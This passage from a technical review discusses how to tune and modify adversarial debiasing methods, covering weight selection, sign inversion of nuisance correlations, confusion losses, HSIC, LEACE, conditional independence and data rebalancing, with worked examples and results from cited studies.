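The gap crosses zero somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 3, and the final zero comes from the collapse. Without the signs, the gaps would be 50, 34, 18, 12 and 0, which would suggest that every increase in λ brings the model closer to independence. The signs also help in choosing the next λ to try. If the gap changes evenly with the logarithm of λ, it reaches zero near λ = 2, so that is the next value to try. Someone who saw only 18 and 12 would probably try a value above 3.

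Results at λ = 3 vary a lot between runs. Suppose the five runs had gaps of −30, −20, −12, −2 and +4. Keeping the best run gives a gap of −2, which is close to zero, but the expected gap for a new run at the same λ is about −12, the average of the five. Five runs are also too few to determine the sign of the average gap, since its 95% confidence interval extends from about −29 to +5.

### An absolute gap in a real tutorial

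Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* contains an unmentioned sign change of this kind. The guide trains networks on the Adult income data, aiming for demographic parity. It reports how often each network assigns people to a "positive" class, which the accuracies imply is the low earners. The table below converts these figures to the share of people predicted to earn more than $50,000. Its last row comes from Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, which runs almost the same code as the guide's second example.

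| | Women | Men | Men minus women | Gap as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default weight of 1 | 2.1% | 51.5% | +49.4 | 0.494 |
| Rising weight, first run | 25.7% | 12.9% | −12.7 | 0.127 |
| Rising weight, second run | 6.8% | 10.2% | +3.3 | 0.033 |

With the default weight, the gap was more than twice the roughly 19 points that Beutel and colleagues and Zhao and Gordon found in ordinary networks. In the first run with a rising weight, the network predicted a high income for women twice as often as for men, although men in these data are almost three times as likely to have one. The guide describes this result as a "much lower demographic parity difference". Fairlearn defines that measure as the largest group's rate minus the smallest group's, so it can't be negative.

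The two runs with a rising weight are weak evidence that the weight caused the reversal. The code sets the weight to 0.3 times the square root of the step number. It stops training once the gap is below 3 points, accuracy is above 80%, and the network doesn't put nearly everyone in one class. The second run met these conditions at step 150, when the weight was about 3.7. The first run apparently never met them, in which case its weight would have reached about 17 by the end of ten epochs. But these are single runs, the first also trained for much longer, and the network's final layer is a sigmoid, which the guide advises against.

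The second run also shows a problem with stopping training as soon as a model meets a target. The check that ended training recorded a gap of 0.35 points, but the gap on the test data was 3.3 points, above the limit of 3. A program that checks repeatedly and stops at the first success is likely to stop when the measured gap is low by chance.

### Tuning with a signed measure

Sanford and colleagues avoid the sign problem by tracking a signed measure of bias alongside overall prediction error when they tune the weight for their forest-cover model. They estimate both with cross-fitting. They divide the labelled data into three parts, train on two and predict the third, then rotate the parts so that no prediction comes from a model trained on the same point.

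On real forest data, increasing the weight from 0 to 1 quickly removed the bias. The prediction error rose when the main model was a logistic regression, as the researchers had expected, but fell when it was a deep network. They suggest that the adversary kept the network from overfitting. If so, a search based on accuracy alone would also have favoured a positive weight for the network, though not for the logistic regression.

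The procedure needs enough labelled points to represent the whole area of study and to detect bias reliably. In Sanford and colleagues' simulation, where the true bias was 0.025, detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 2,500 labelled points. They also warn that a single training run doesn't always work. The adversarial model usually came closer to the true effect than the ordinary one, but sometimes the ordinary model did better.

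### Accuracy budgets and invariance targets

With an accuracy budget, you choose the largest λ that keeps accuracy within a fixed tolerance of the ordinary model's. This is easy to apply because the validation data doesn't need labels for b. But the chosen λ depends mostly on the tolerance. In the invented table, a tolerance of 1 point gives λ = 0.3, 5 points gives λ = 1, and 20 points gives λ = 3, which is the inverted model. The rule also doesn't check whether the adversarial training has worked.

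That matters in a study by Dang and colleagues, who swept λ for four types of network that predict students' results on Open University assessments, with gender as the nuisance label. Their fairness measure is ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves. An ROC curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold, so ABROCA reflects differences in how well the model ranks students within each group. The table gives ABROCA, with overall AUROC in brackets.

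| λ | DKT | DKVMN | SAKT | AKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.841) | 0.015 (0.839) | 0.019 (0.839) |
| 0.1 | 0.018 (0.839) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.014 (0.838) | 0.018 (0.838) |
| 0.3 | 0.020 (0.839) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.015 (0.838) | 0.017 (0.839) |
| 1 | 0.018 (0.838) | 0.018 (0.839) | 0.017 (0.837) | 0.004 (0.711) |

Allowing AUROC to fall by up to 0.005 would mean choosing λ = 1 for the first three networks, which is no fairer than training without an adversary. For AKT it would mean choosing λ = 0.3, where ABROCA is 0.002 lower. ABROCA varied by more than that, 0.0034, between ordinary networks trained from different seeds, so the difference may be noise.

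An invariance target instead selects the smallest λ that brings a measure of dependence below a threshold. It requires labels for b and a defensible threshold. For AKT, a strict limit on ABROCA would select λ = 1 and lower AUROC by 13 points. The fairness gain at that setting is also uncertain. When Dang and colleagues resampled the students, they could not distinguish the gain from zero (p = 0.20), because a model that ranks everyone badly gives noisy ROC curves. They call the result a cliff because little changes up to λ = 0.3, but AKT loses most of its useful accuracy at λ = 1. However, they tested no values between 0.3 and 1 and used only one seed per setting, so there could be a usable weight in that range.

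The adversary's loss is a poor target. In Dang and colleagues' sweep, every adversary's loss was at chance level (the entropy of the group proportions) when λ was 1. But AKT's adversary had already reached that level at λ = 0.1, so a rule based on the loss would have accepted that weight even though ABROCA had hardly changed. A newly trained probe is a better test of z, but a collapsed model also passes it. Any invariance target therefore needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy, preferably well above that of a constant prediction.

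### Pareto fronts

One can also plot accuracy against the gap for every trained model and keep the Pareto front, instead of fixing a threshold in advance. This removes any model that is worse than another on both measures, but it rarely leaves just one. In the invented table, all five models, including the collapsed one, are on the front for matched accuracy and absolute gap. If uncorrelated accuracy replaces matched accuracy, λ = 0 and λ = 0.3 drop out because λ = 1 is better on both measures.

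Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys turned the front into a full procedure in their July 2026 study of hiring. They measure the model's error by MAE, the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded suitability scores. For unfairness they use the KL divergence between men's and women's predicted scores, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The procedure then has four steps:

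1. For each value of a fairness weight α between 0 and 5, an automatic search tries 50 combinations of settings, including λ, and keeps the one with the lowest MAE + α × KL on validation data.
2. Of these winners, only the Pareto-efficient ones remain.
3. Any model whose MAE is more than 30% above that of the α = 0 winner drops out. For scrubbed biographies, the limit is 10%.
4. The model with the lowest KL divergence wins, and its settings are used to train a final model on all the training data.

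Users don't have to set λ by hand, but they still have to choose the tolerance, which matters in the same way as an accuracy budget. The selected α was between 0.1 and 0.5 for the original biographies and between 0.1 and 1 for the scrubbed ones. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys don't report the λ for each α, so readers can't tell how strong the adversary was.

KL divergence also does not indicate which sex a model favours, so the procedure could in principle select a model that had started to favour women. The separate results for each sex suggest that it did not, because all 18 adversarial models, nine for each version of the biographies, still found a larger share of the best-qualified men than of the best-qualified women.

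### Distance to the ideal point

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, describe a way to get a single winner from the front. With accuracy P and a fairness score F that both have a maximum of 1, they compute

$$\sqrt{(1-P)^2+(1-F)^2},$$

the distance from the model to the ideal point where both are perfect, and choose the model with the smallest distance. A model that improves on both measures always gets closer, so the winner is on the Pareto front. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) uses the same distance to select models trained on data with different mixes of groups and labels.

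With a fairness score of 1 minus the absolute gap, the distances in the invented table are 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.26 and 0.50 on matched data, so the rule selects λ = 1. If uncorrelated accuracy replaces matched accuracy, the distance is 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0.22 at λ = 3, so the rule selects the inverted model. This is reasonable if a gap of −12 is less harmful than one of +18, but the distance doesn't show that the gap has changed sign.

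The distance gives more weight to whichever of accuracy and fairness is further from perfect, so it isn't neutral between them. Han and colleagues' ordinary model, which classifies people's biographies by profession, had an accuracy of 82% and a fairness score of 58%. From there, gaining one point of fairness shortens the distance about 2.3 times as much as gaining one point of accuracy, because fairness is 42 points short of perfect and accuracy is 18. Measuring fairness differently would change this ratio, and Han and colleagues list many ways to combine the gaps for different groups and professions into one score. They acknowledge that the distance, as they compute it, assumes users have no preference between the two goals.

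*Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* (2025) makes the preference explicit. The user picks a number between 0 and 1, which sets how far along the Pareto front the target point lies, from the most relevant recommendations to the fairest ones. The method then selects the model closest to that point.

The choice of selection rule can also decide which method appears best. Han and colleagues compared null-space projection with three adversarial methods, selecting the settings for each by seven criteria. Each of the four methods came first under at least one criterion. Null-space projection was 0.419 from the ideal point when they selected its most accurate model, but 0.702 when they selected its fairest. They recommend comparing methods by the area under the whole trade-off curve, which avoids selecting a setting but doesn't help someone who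 needs to choose λ.

### An outside objective

The rules above all require someone to decide how much accuracy a given amount of independence is worth. Sometimes the purpose of the model settles this. Louppe and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out jets (sprays of particles) that come from fast W bosons among far more common ordinary jets. What matters to a physicist is how convincingly the selected events would reveal a new signal. A rough formula for this significance is

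$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{N+\sigma^2}},$$

where S is the expected number of signal events, N the number of background events, and σ the uncertainty about N that comes from the nuisance. For example, a classifier that keeps 50 signal and 100 background events, with σ = 20, has a significance of 2.2. One that keeps only 45 signal events but reduces σ to 5 has a significance of 4.0. It is less accurate but more useful.

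Louppe and colleagues used a more exact version of this measure. Their nuisance label was whether a recording contained pile-up, which meant an average of 50 extra collisions. They penalised dependence on this label only among the ordinary jets, because they were testing whether those jets alone could explain the data. Averaged over five runs, the best significance was about 7 without an adversary and about 7.8 at λ = 10. It was lower at λ = 500 because the network had lost too much accuracy.

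*Adversarial domain adaptation to reduce sample bias* found a similar peak at an intermediate weight, close to the λ that gave the best AUROC on the target sample. The source and target scores also agreed at that λ.

Such an objective needs a believable estimate of the damage the nuisance does. Particle physicists can often get one from simulations. For a hiring model, someone would have to assign a number to the harm of an unequal error, which is the decision the formula was supposed to settle.

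### Which validation data?

Even a good rule can fail on the wrong data. The overall accuracy is again qa + (1 − q)c, where q is the share of validation patients who fit the training pattern, a the accuracy on them and c the accuracy on the rest. As λ rises from zero, a usually falls and c rises. Increasing λ further improves the score only while

$$\frac{\text{gain in } c}{\text{loss in } a}\;>\;\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

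On matched data with q = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19. Raising λ must therefore gain at least 19 points on the exceptions for each point it loses on the typical patients, so validation favours too small a λ. On reversed data this threshold is 1/19, and validation favours too large a λ. On uncorrelated data the threshold is 1.

In the invented table, going from λ = 0 to 0.3 lowers a from 97% to 96% and raises c from 47% to 62%, but the gain in c is still too small to improve accuracy on matched data. Going from λ = 1 to 3 lowers a from 92% to 76% and raises c from 74% to 88%. This reduces accuracy on uncorrelated data but raises it substantially on reversed data, so tuning on the reversed set selects the inverted model. Grand and Belinkov risked this when they tuned their networks on VQA-CP's reversed test set.

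The physics classifier shows the opposite error. Its source AUROC was 0.776 without an adversary and 0.757 or 0.760 with the weights that worked best on the target. Anyone who validated on the source sample would have chosen no adversary over either of these weights and lost about 10 points of AUROC on the target.

Without an uncorrelated validation set, reweighting can imitate one. Dang and colleagues give each training case a weight proportional to

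$$\frac{P(b)\,P(y)}{P(b,y)},$$

and the same weights work for validation scores. In the skewed X-rays, each typical patient gets a weight of 0.25/0.475 = 0.53 and each exception a weight of 0.25/0.025 = 10. Both kinds of patient then count equally, and the score becomes (a + c)/2. The same weights can be used for the signed gap.

Reweighting makes the validation score noisier. In a validation set of 2,000 patients, 100 exceptions would carry half of the total weight, and the weighted score would be about as precise as one from 380 equally weighted patients. With the perfect correlation that Jabbour and colleagues built into their training data, there would be no exceptions to reweight until someone collected them.

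Reweighting doesn't correct wrong labels either. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys train and validate on suitability scores with a deliberate gender bias, because real employers would rarely have unbiased ones. They point out that MAE then measures agreement with biased judgements, so a slightly higher MAE can be preferable. A tight tolerance on MAE could therefore exclude the models that removed the most bias. Their synthetic data also includes unbiased scores, which they kept for the final evaluation. A real employer might instead ask people who don't know the applicants' sex to rescore a small sample of applications.

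The right evaluation data also depend on which kind of independence is wanted. To test whether a model's predictions differ between men and women with the same diagnosis, one can use data in which b and y are uncorrelated, or reweight the scores. Demographic parity concerns the people the model will be used on, so its gap should be measured on a sample of them, even if b and y are correlated in that sample.

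### Choosing without labels from the place of use

A hospital that adapts a model from elsewhere may have plenty of its own X-rays but no diagnoses for them. Here b is the hospital an image came from, and nobody can measure accuracy on the target images. A traditional approach is importance weighting, which counts a labelled source case more heavily if similar cases are common in the target data. This fails when the target contains cases unlike anything in the source, because no weight can make up for missing examples.

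Zellinger, Shepeleva and colleagues, in *The balancing principle for parameter choice in distance-regularized domain adaptation* (2021), compare the trained models with each other instead. They start from known upper limits on the target error, of the form

$$\text{target error}(\lambda)\;\le\;D(\lambda)+E(\lambda).$$

D measures how different the source and target representations are, and it falls as λ rises. E measures the remaining error, including error from information the encoder has discarded. Nobody can compute E without target labels, but it never exceeds some constant B. Zellinger and colleagues aim for the λ at which D/D(0) equals E/B, where D(0) is the starting value of D.

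They can estimate this point because two models that disagree about a case can't both be right. Below the balance point, E(λ) is at most B·D(λ)/D(0), so a model's target error is at most D(λ)(1 + B/D(0)). Take a model at weight $\lambda_i$ and another at a lower weight $\lambda_j$. If both are below the balance point, the share of target cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their errors, and therefore at most

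$$D(\lambda_j)\left(2+\frac{2B}{D(0)}\right).$$

Every part of this limit can be computed without target labels. The method goes through the weights in increasing order and rejects any model that disagrees too much with a model at a lower weight. It then chooses the largest weight that passes. (If E doesn't rise steadily with λ, its highest value so far takes its place in the argument.)

In a toy problem where part of the target data lay outside the range of the source data, the best weight was 1. The balancing principle gave this weight, while importance weighting gave 0, which means no adaptation. Zellinger and colleagues report that their method did as well as or better than existing ones on benchmark datasets.

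The test can be quite loose, though. For one standard error limit, B is 3. If D(0) is 1, two models may disagree on up to a fraction 8 × D(λ_j) of the cases, so the test can't reject anything until D has fallen below 0.125. A model with an inverted correlation would probably disagree with its predecessors on many cases, but the test would reject it only if the limit on disagreement was already tight.

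*Parameter Choice and Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Deep Domain-Invariant Learning* (2024) presents the same principle. *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation* (2023) combines models trained with different settings instead of choosing a single λ. Its experiments cover 11 adaptation methods, including gradient reversal, on text, images and body sensor data. With enough data, the combined model's target error is guaranteed to be at most twice that of the best possible combination.

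## Which changes to the method lower the risk of inversion?

Inversion can come from the training dynamics or from the training objective, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the adversary lags behind the encoder, it helps to use a loss that stops pushing the encoder once the adversary is at chance level, or to train without an adversary. If the objective is marginal independence and b is correlated with y, even perfect training can produce a negative weight on b, and preventing that requires a different objective or different training data.

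### Stopping the push at chance level

*Ethical Adversaries* (2020) warns that maximising the adversary's loss can, in the worst case, push the encoder to the opposite optimum for the protected attribute. *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* (2023) modifies its adversarial loss partly to avoid leaking "flipped sensitive attributes".

A common remedy is the confusion loss, which Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, used to adapt image classifiers to new kinds of photographs. The adversary trains as usual, but the encoder no longer tries to maximise the adversary's loss. If p is the adversary's probability that a patient is a woman, the encoder minimises

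$$L_{\text{conf}}=-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 0.5. Its gradient with respect to the adversary's score is p − 0.5, so the push disappears at chance level and changes direction beyond it.

Roy and Boddeti use a closely related method, in which the encoder maximises the entropy (the uncertainty) of the adversary's output. The table uses the earlier example, where z is m for every woman and −m for every man, and a fixed adversary's score for "woman" is 2z. A positive push lowers m.

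| m | Probability of true label | Gradient reversal | Confusion loss | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 1.76 | −0.76 | −0.42 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 1.96 | −0.96 | −0.14 |

Both alternatives push m back towards zero after an overshoot, even if the adversary's coefficient has the wrong sign, because they penalise confidence in either direction. Roy and Boddeti found the same difference in a small linear game with the task head held at zero, where ordinary adversarial training circled the equilibrium while maximum entropy converged to it.

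A large λ can still make m overshoot zero. With λ = 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, one confusion step moves m from 1 to 0.24. If the adversary's coefficient were 6 instead of 2, the same step would move m to about −2, and the next would bring it back to about 1.

The target also needs adjusting when the groups differ in size. If 23% of patients are women, an adversary that has no information about a patient should output 0.23, and a target of 0.5 would keep pushing the output away from that value. Replacing the two halves in the formula with the group shares π and 1 − π solves this by changing the gradient to p − π. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) instead weights rare classes more heavily, so that an adversary with no information would give each class the same probability.

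Combining the two kinds of loss can undo the benefit. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), a study of melanoma classification, describes a hybrid of gradient reversal and a confusion loss. With equal weights, the two pushes in the table add up to 1.00 in every row, so the combined push never falls to zero.

### How well do confusion losses work?

Alvi and colleagues tested their confusion loss on photographs of actors. They trained a network to recognise gender from young women and older men only, then tested it on equal numbers of men and women of each age. The confusion loss raised accuracy from 70% to 86%. When they trained on older women and young men instead, accuracy rose from 62% to 82%. These averages don't rule out an inversion large enough to matter. At 86%, for example, accuracy could be up to about 28 points higher on faces that break the training pattern than on those that fit it.

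Alvi and colleagues did not compare their loss with gradient reversal, but *Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) made such a comparison for networks that identify a writer's native language from English text. These networks tend to rely on the topic, for example by taking a mention of Sweden as a sign of a Swedish author. Kumar and colleagues' loss trains the encoder to make an adversary's predicted topic probabilities uniform. The table gives accuracy on essays, with 11 native languages, and on Reddit posts, with 10.

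| | Essays, familiar questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, European forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| Uniform target | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

Gradient reversal did little better than chance on the essays, but the paper reports only one weight for it, 0.2. The uniform target also came with alternating training and several adversaries, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement. On Reddit, it did worse than ordinary training even on the unfamiliar forums. The researchers also found that after the adversary's output became uniform, a retrained adversary could recover the topics, because the encoder had stored them in another form.

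In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, however, *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found gradient reversal generally more effective than a confusion loss. Gradient reversal was also faster, because the confusion loss requires separate updates for the adversary and the encoder.

Roy and Boddeti report better results for maximum entropy than for ordinary adversarial training on most of their tasks. In one task, a network recognised 38 people under five lighting directions. Both methods identified the person 89% of the time, but a probe recovered the lighting direction 57% of the time after ordinary adversarial training and 40% after maximum entropy. On the Adult income data, a probe for gender was 67.7% accurate after ordinary adversarial training and 65.5% after maximum entropy, but this difference means little because always guessing "man" is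 about 67.5% accurate.

For a bias-only adversary, a uniform target removes the extra reward for favouring the unusual answer but still penalises the question encoder for encoding legitimate clues.

None of these losses changes the goal of marginal independence, so when b and y are related, λ still sets the trade-off between the encoder's two objectives.

### Replacing the adversary

Another way to avoid lag is to calculate the dependence between z and b directly. A widely used measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), for which *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) gives the formula

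$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{\mathrm{trace}(K_zHK_bH)}{(n-1)^2}.$$

For a batch of n cases, $K_z$ holds the similarity between each pair of representations, and $K_b$ holds the similarity between their nuisance labels. H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when cases that are similar in z also tend to be similar in b. It is never negative, and an inverted code doesn't lower it, because reversing the sign of z leaves the usual similarities unchanged.

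The relationships HSIC can detect depend on the similarity function. If similarity is the product of two numbers, HSIC equals the squared covariance, which can miss a relationship entirely. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: a number spread evenly around zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. More flexible functions can detect this relationship, but they take a lot of computation on large datasets. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) notes that shortcuts such as computing HSIC on small batches add an approximation whose quality needs tuning.

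Moyer and colleagues replace the adversary with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the input x from z and b. They penalise an upper bound on the information that z contains about b:

$$I(z;b)\;\le\;E\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z))\big]-E\big[\log p(x\mid z,b)\big]-H(x\mid b).$$

The first term measures how much z reveals about x, the second is the reconstruction error, and the third is a constant. Because the decoder already receives b, storing b in z raises the first term without improving the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder are also trained to lower the same loss, so training doesn't depend on one network keeping up with an opposing one. A poor decoder inflates the estimate of leakage, whereas a poor adversary lowers it.

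On the Adult data, a probe recovered gender 77.6% of the time with this method and 88.8% with an adversarial one, so a good deal of information about gender remained. Income accuracy was 84.2% with this method and 83.1% with the adversarial one. Roy and Boddeti got 67.7% gender recovery with the same adversarial method, which shows that such figures depend heavily on how both the encoder and the probe are trained.

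Moyer and colleagues' penalty and ordinary HSIC both still need a weight λ and still encourage marginal independence. The linear example in which the weight on b became negative used a squared covariance penalty and no adversary, so replacing the adversary can't prevent that inversion.

### Erasing the nuisance label with a formula

*LEACE* (2023) removes b from a finished representation in one calculation. It proves that a linear classifier can't predict b better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average z, or equivalently when z and b have zero covariance. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest change on average:

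$$r(z)=z-W^{+}PW\,(z-E[z]).$$

Here W rescales z so that its features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions correlated with b, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For two groups, this removes at most one direction.

LEACE has no λ to tune and no training that could oscillate, but the inversion remains. In the linear example, the inputs were $x_1$ and b, and the only linear combinations uncorrelated with b are multiples of $x_1-0.8b$, so LEACE leaves only those. A regression on them gives $x_1$ a weight of 0.265 and b a weight of −0.212, the same weights as an infinitely strong penalty. A nonlinear classifier may still recover b from what LEACE leaves.

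He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this kind of erasure conflicts with its conditional counterpart. Suppose z has the same average for both groups among cases with the same label: $\bar z_1$ among the sick and $\bar z_0$ among the healthy. With $\pi_b$ again the share of group b that is sick, the overall averages of the two groups differ by

$$(\bar z_1-\bar z_0)(\pi_1-\pi_0).$$

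If the base rates differ, this is zero only when sick and healthy people have the same average z, which leaves a linear task head with no signal to use.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on chest X-rays, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the nuisance label. The two often occur together. After erasure, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Some tube information therefore remained, even though a probe for tubes did worse overall than a guess from the diagnosis alone.

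TC-LEACE, an alternative to LEACE, equalises the group averages separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the task performance that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE, and its conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. On celebrity photographs, the gain was concentrated where b and y were strongly related.

### Comparing only cases with the same label

Conditional independence rules out the negative weight in the linear example, where the prediction is $f=w_1x_1+w_2b$. Among cases with the same y, $x_1$ varies only because of its independent noise (of variance 1), so

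$$\mathrm{cov}(f,b\mid y)=0.36\,w_2,$$

where 0.36 is the variance of b that remains once s is known. Independence therefore requires $w_2=0$. The error is then $(1-w_1)^2+w_1^2$, which is smallest at $w_1=0.5$. The best prediction is $0.5x_1$, with an error of 0.5. Because b plays no part in it, the error is the same on matched, uncorrelated and reversed data.

A partial penalty is safe too. If the objective adds μ times the squared conditional covariance, the best weight on b is

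$$w_2=\frac{0.4}{0.68+0.13\mu}.$$

With the conditional penalty, the weight on b falls from +0.588 towards zero as μ grows but never becomes negative, whereas the marginal penalty took it to −0.212. The calculation also rules out compensation through proxies, because conditional independence still requires a weight of zero when the model receives a noisy version of b instead of b itself.

After their proof in favour of conditional independence, Reimers and colleagues tested three measures of conditional dependence, including a conditional HSIC, on tiny images of crosses and squares. In the training set, every cross was green and every square was violet, but in the test set shape and colour were unrelated.

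When the task was to recognise the shape, ordinary training reached 81.9% accuracy and the conditional measures reached 84.0% to 85.4%. Making HSIC conditional raised accuracy from 74.4% to 84.6% when the task was to recognise the shape, and from 59.0% to 86.8% when it was to recognise the colour.

The gains were smaller on photographs of cats and dogs, where fur colour was the nuisance variable. The first column gives the share of dogs in the training set that had dark fur, which was also the share of cats in that set that had light fur. In the test set, fur colour and species were unrelated.

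| Dogs with dark fur | Ordinary training | HSIC | Conditional HSIC | Adversary given y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% | 78.5% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% | 73.1% |

Conditional HSIC beat ordinary HSIC at every partial correlation, but it was never more than two points better than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues' design for equalized odds, shown in the last column, did worse than ordinary training in every row. The evidence therefore favours conditional dependence measures, but there is little support for a conditional adversary. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Reimers and colleagues searched for good settings for their own methods and used published settings for the others. They also didn't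 use a reversed test set, so the results can't show whether ordinary HSIC lost accuracy because of an inversion or for some other reason.

Conditional measures are also less stable because they need enough cases from both groups within each label. In the skewed X-ray data, a batch of 128 images would contain only about three sick women.

Sanford and colleagues give the adversary the prediction error instead of the prediction. This also prevents the inversion in the linear example, but the model still uses b. Ordinary least squares already makes the error uncorrelated with every input, so the adversary would leave the weight on b at +0.588. Their design is better suited to research that needs errors unrelated to b than to a classifier that should ignore b.

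### When conditioning on the label is wrong

Conditioning on y assumes that the labels are correct, so it preserves any bias in them. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are qualified, but past employers recorded a quarter of the qualified women as unqualified. A model that perfectly reproduces these records satisfies equalized odds, but it rejects a quarter of the qualified women.

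A model that accepted exactly the qualified applicants would fail the same test, because it would accept the 20% of women who are qualified among those recorded as unqualified, but none of the men recorded as unqualified. The adversary would penalise this difference as bias and push the model towards the employers' mistakes. With labels like these, demographic parity may be the better goal, even though it can require compensation.

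A label can also be accurate but too coarse. If y in the linear example records only whether s is positive, and s and b are normally distributed, s and b still have a correlation of 0.63 among cases with the same y. Making the covariance of f and b zero within each label then requires $w_2=-0.49w_1$. This weight is still negative relative to $w_1$, though less extreme than the $-0.8w_1$ that marginal independence requires. The same problem would arise in the X-ray example if the sick men in the training set were more severely ill than the sick women. Recording severity would help, because the adversary could then compare patients who are equally ill.

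### Removing the correlation from the training data

If b and y are uncorrelated in the training data, there is nothing to compensate for. In the linear example, the covariance of f and b is then $w_2$. Ordinary training gives b a weight of zero and $x_1$ a weight of 0.5, and a marginal penalty of any strength leaves both unchanged. Only an overshoot during training could still cause an inversion.

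Deleting cases, repeating the rare ones or reweighting the losses can balance the training data. With reweighting, the adversary's loss needs the same weights as the task loss, or the adversary still trains on correlated data. In Müller and colleagues' X-ray experiment, balancing alone did better than gradient reversal.

*Gradient Based Activations for Accurate Bias-Free Learning* (Kurmi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient reversal can reduce accuracy when the class is correlated with the attribute the adversary predicts. The experiment used pictures of ten kinds of object. For five kinds, 95% of the pictures were in colour, and for the other five, 95% were in grey, so an adversary could predict colour by recognising the object. Gradient reversal cut the accuracy gap between typical pictures, which had the usual colouring for their kind, and atypical ones from 12.5 points to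 0.4, but accuracy on the typical pictures fell from 94.8% to 87.0%.

Their method hides features from the classifier if the adversary uses them to predict b correctly, and keeps those that lead it to predict b incorrectly. This brought accuracy to about 92% on both kinds of picture. In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to detect heavy makeup and the nuisance variable was gender. Gradient reversal left a gap of 58 points in the original direction, and their method left a gap of 32 points.

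Balancing gets harder as some combinations become rarer. In the skewed X-ray data, deleting patients until all four groups are the same size would leave only 2,184 of the 21,892. Reweighting keeps everyone, but the network still learns about effusion in women from only 546 X-rays. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) likewise finds balancing effective but limited when the training data contain a spurious correlation.

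*Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (2025) varied the correlation between neckties and smiles in photographs of celebrities. The equalized-odds gap grew with the correlation for every debiasing method, although for most it stayed smaller than with ordinary training. The gap was an absolute value, so it can't be used to tell whether a method had learned an inverted correlation.

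*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for data selection. Training an ordinary network on a selected tenth of a set of bird photographs, in which species and background were correlated, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10.4 points. Worst-group accuracy does reflect inversion, because a model that reverses the correlation performs badly on the groups that used to be easy.

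If a combination is missing from the training data, no weight can replace it. With no dark-furred dogs and no light-furred cats, species and fur colour are the same label, and every method in the table above scored between 61% and 63%. In Alvi and colleagues' design, the adversary can train on a separate dataset labelled only for b. An adversary for the X-rays could then learn to recognise sex from a group of patients in which sex and diagnosis are unrelated. That would make it less likely to penalise signs of disease, but the task head would still have no examples of patients with the missing combinations.
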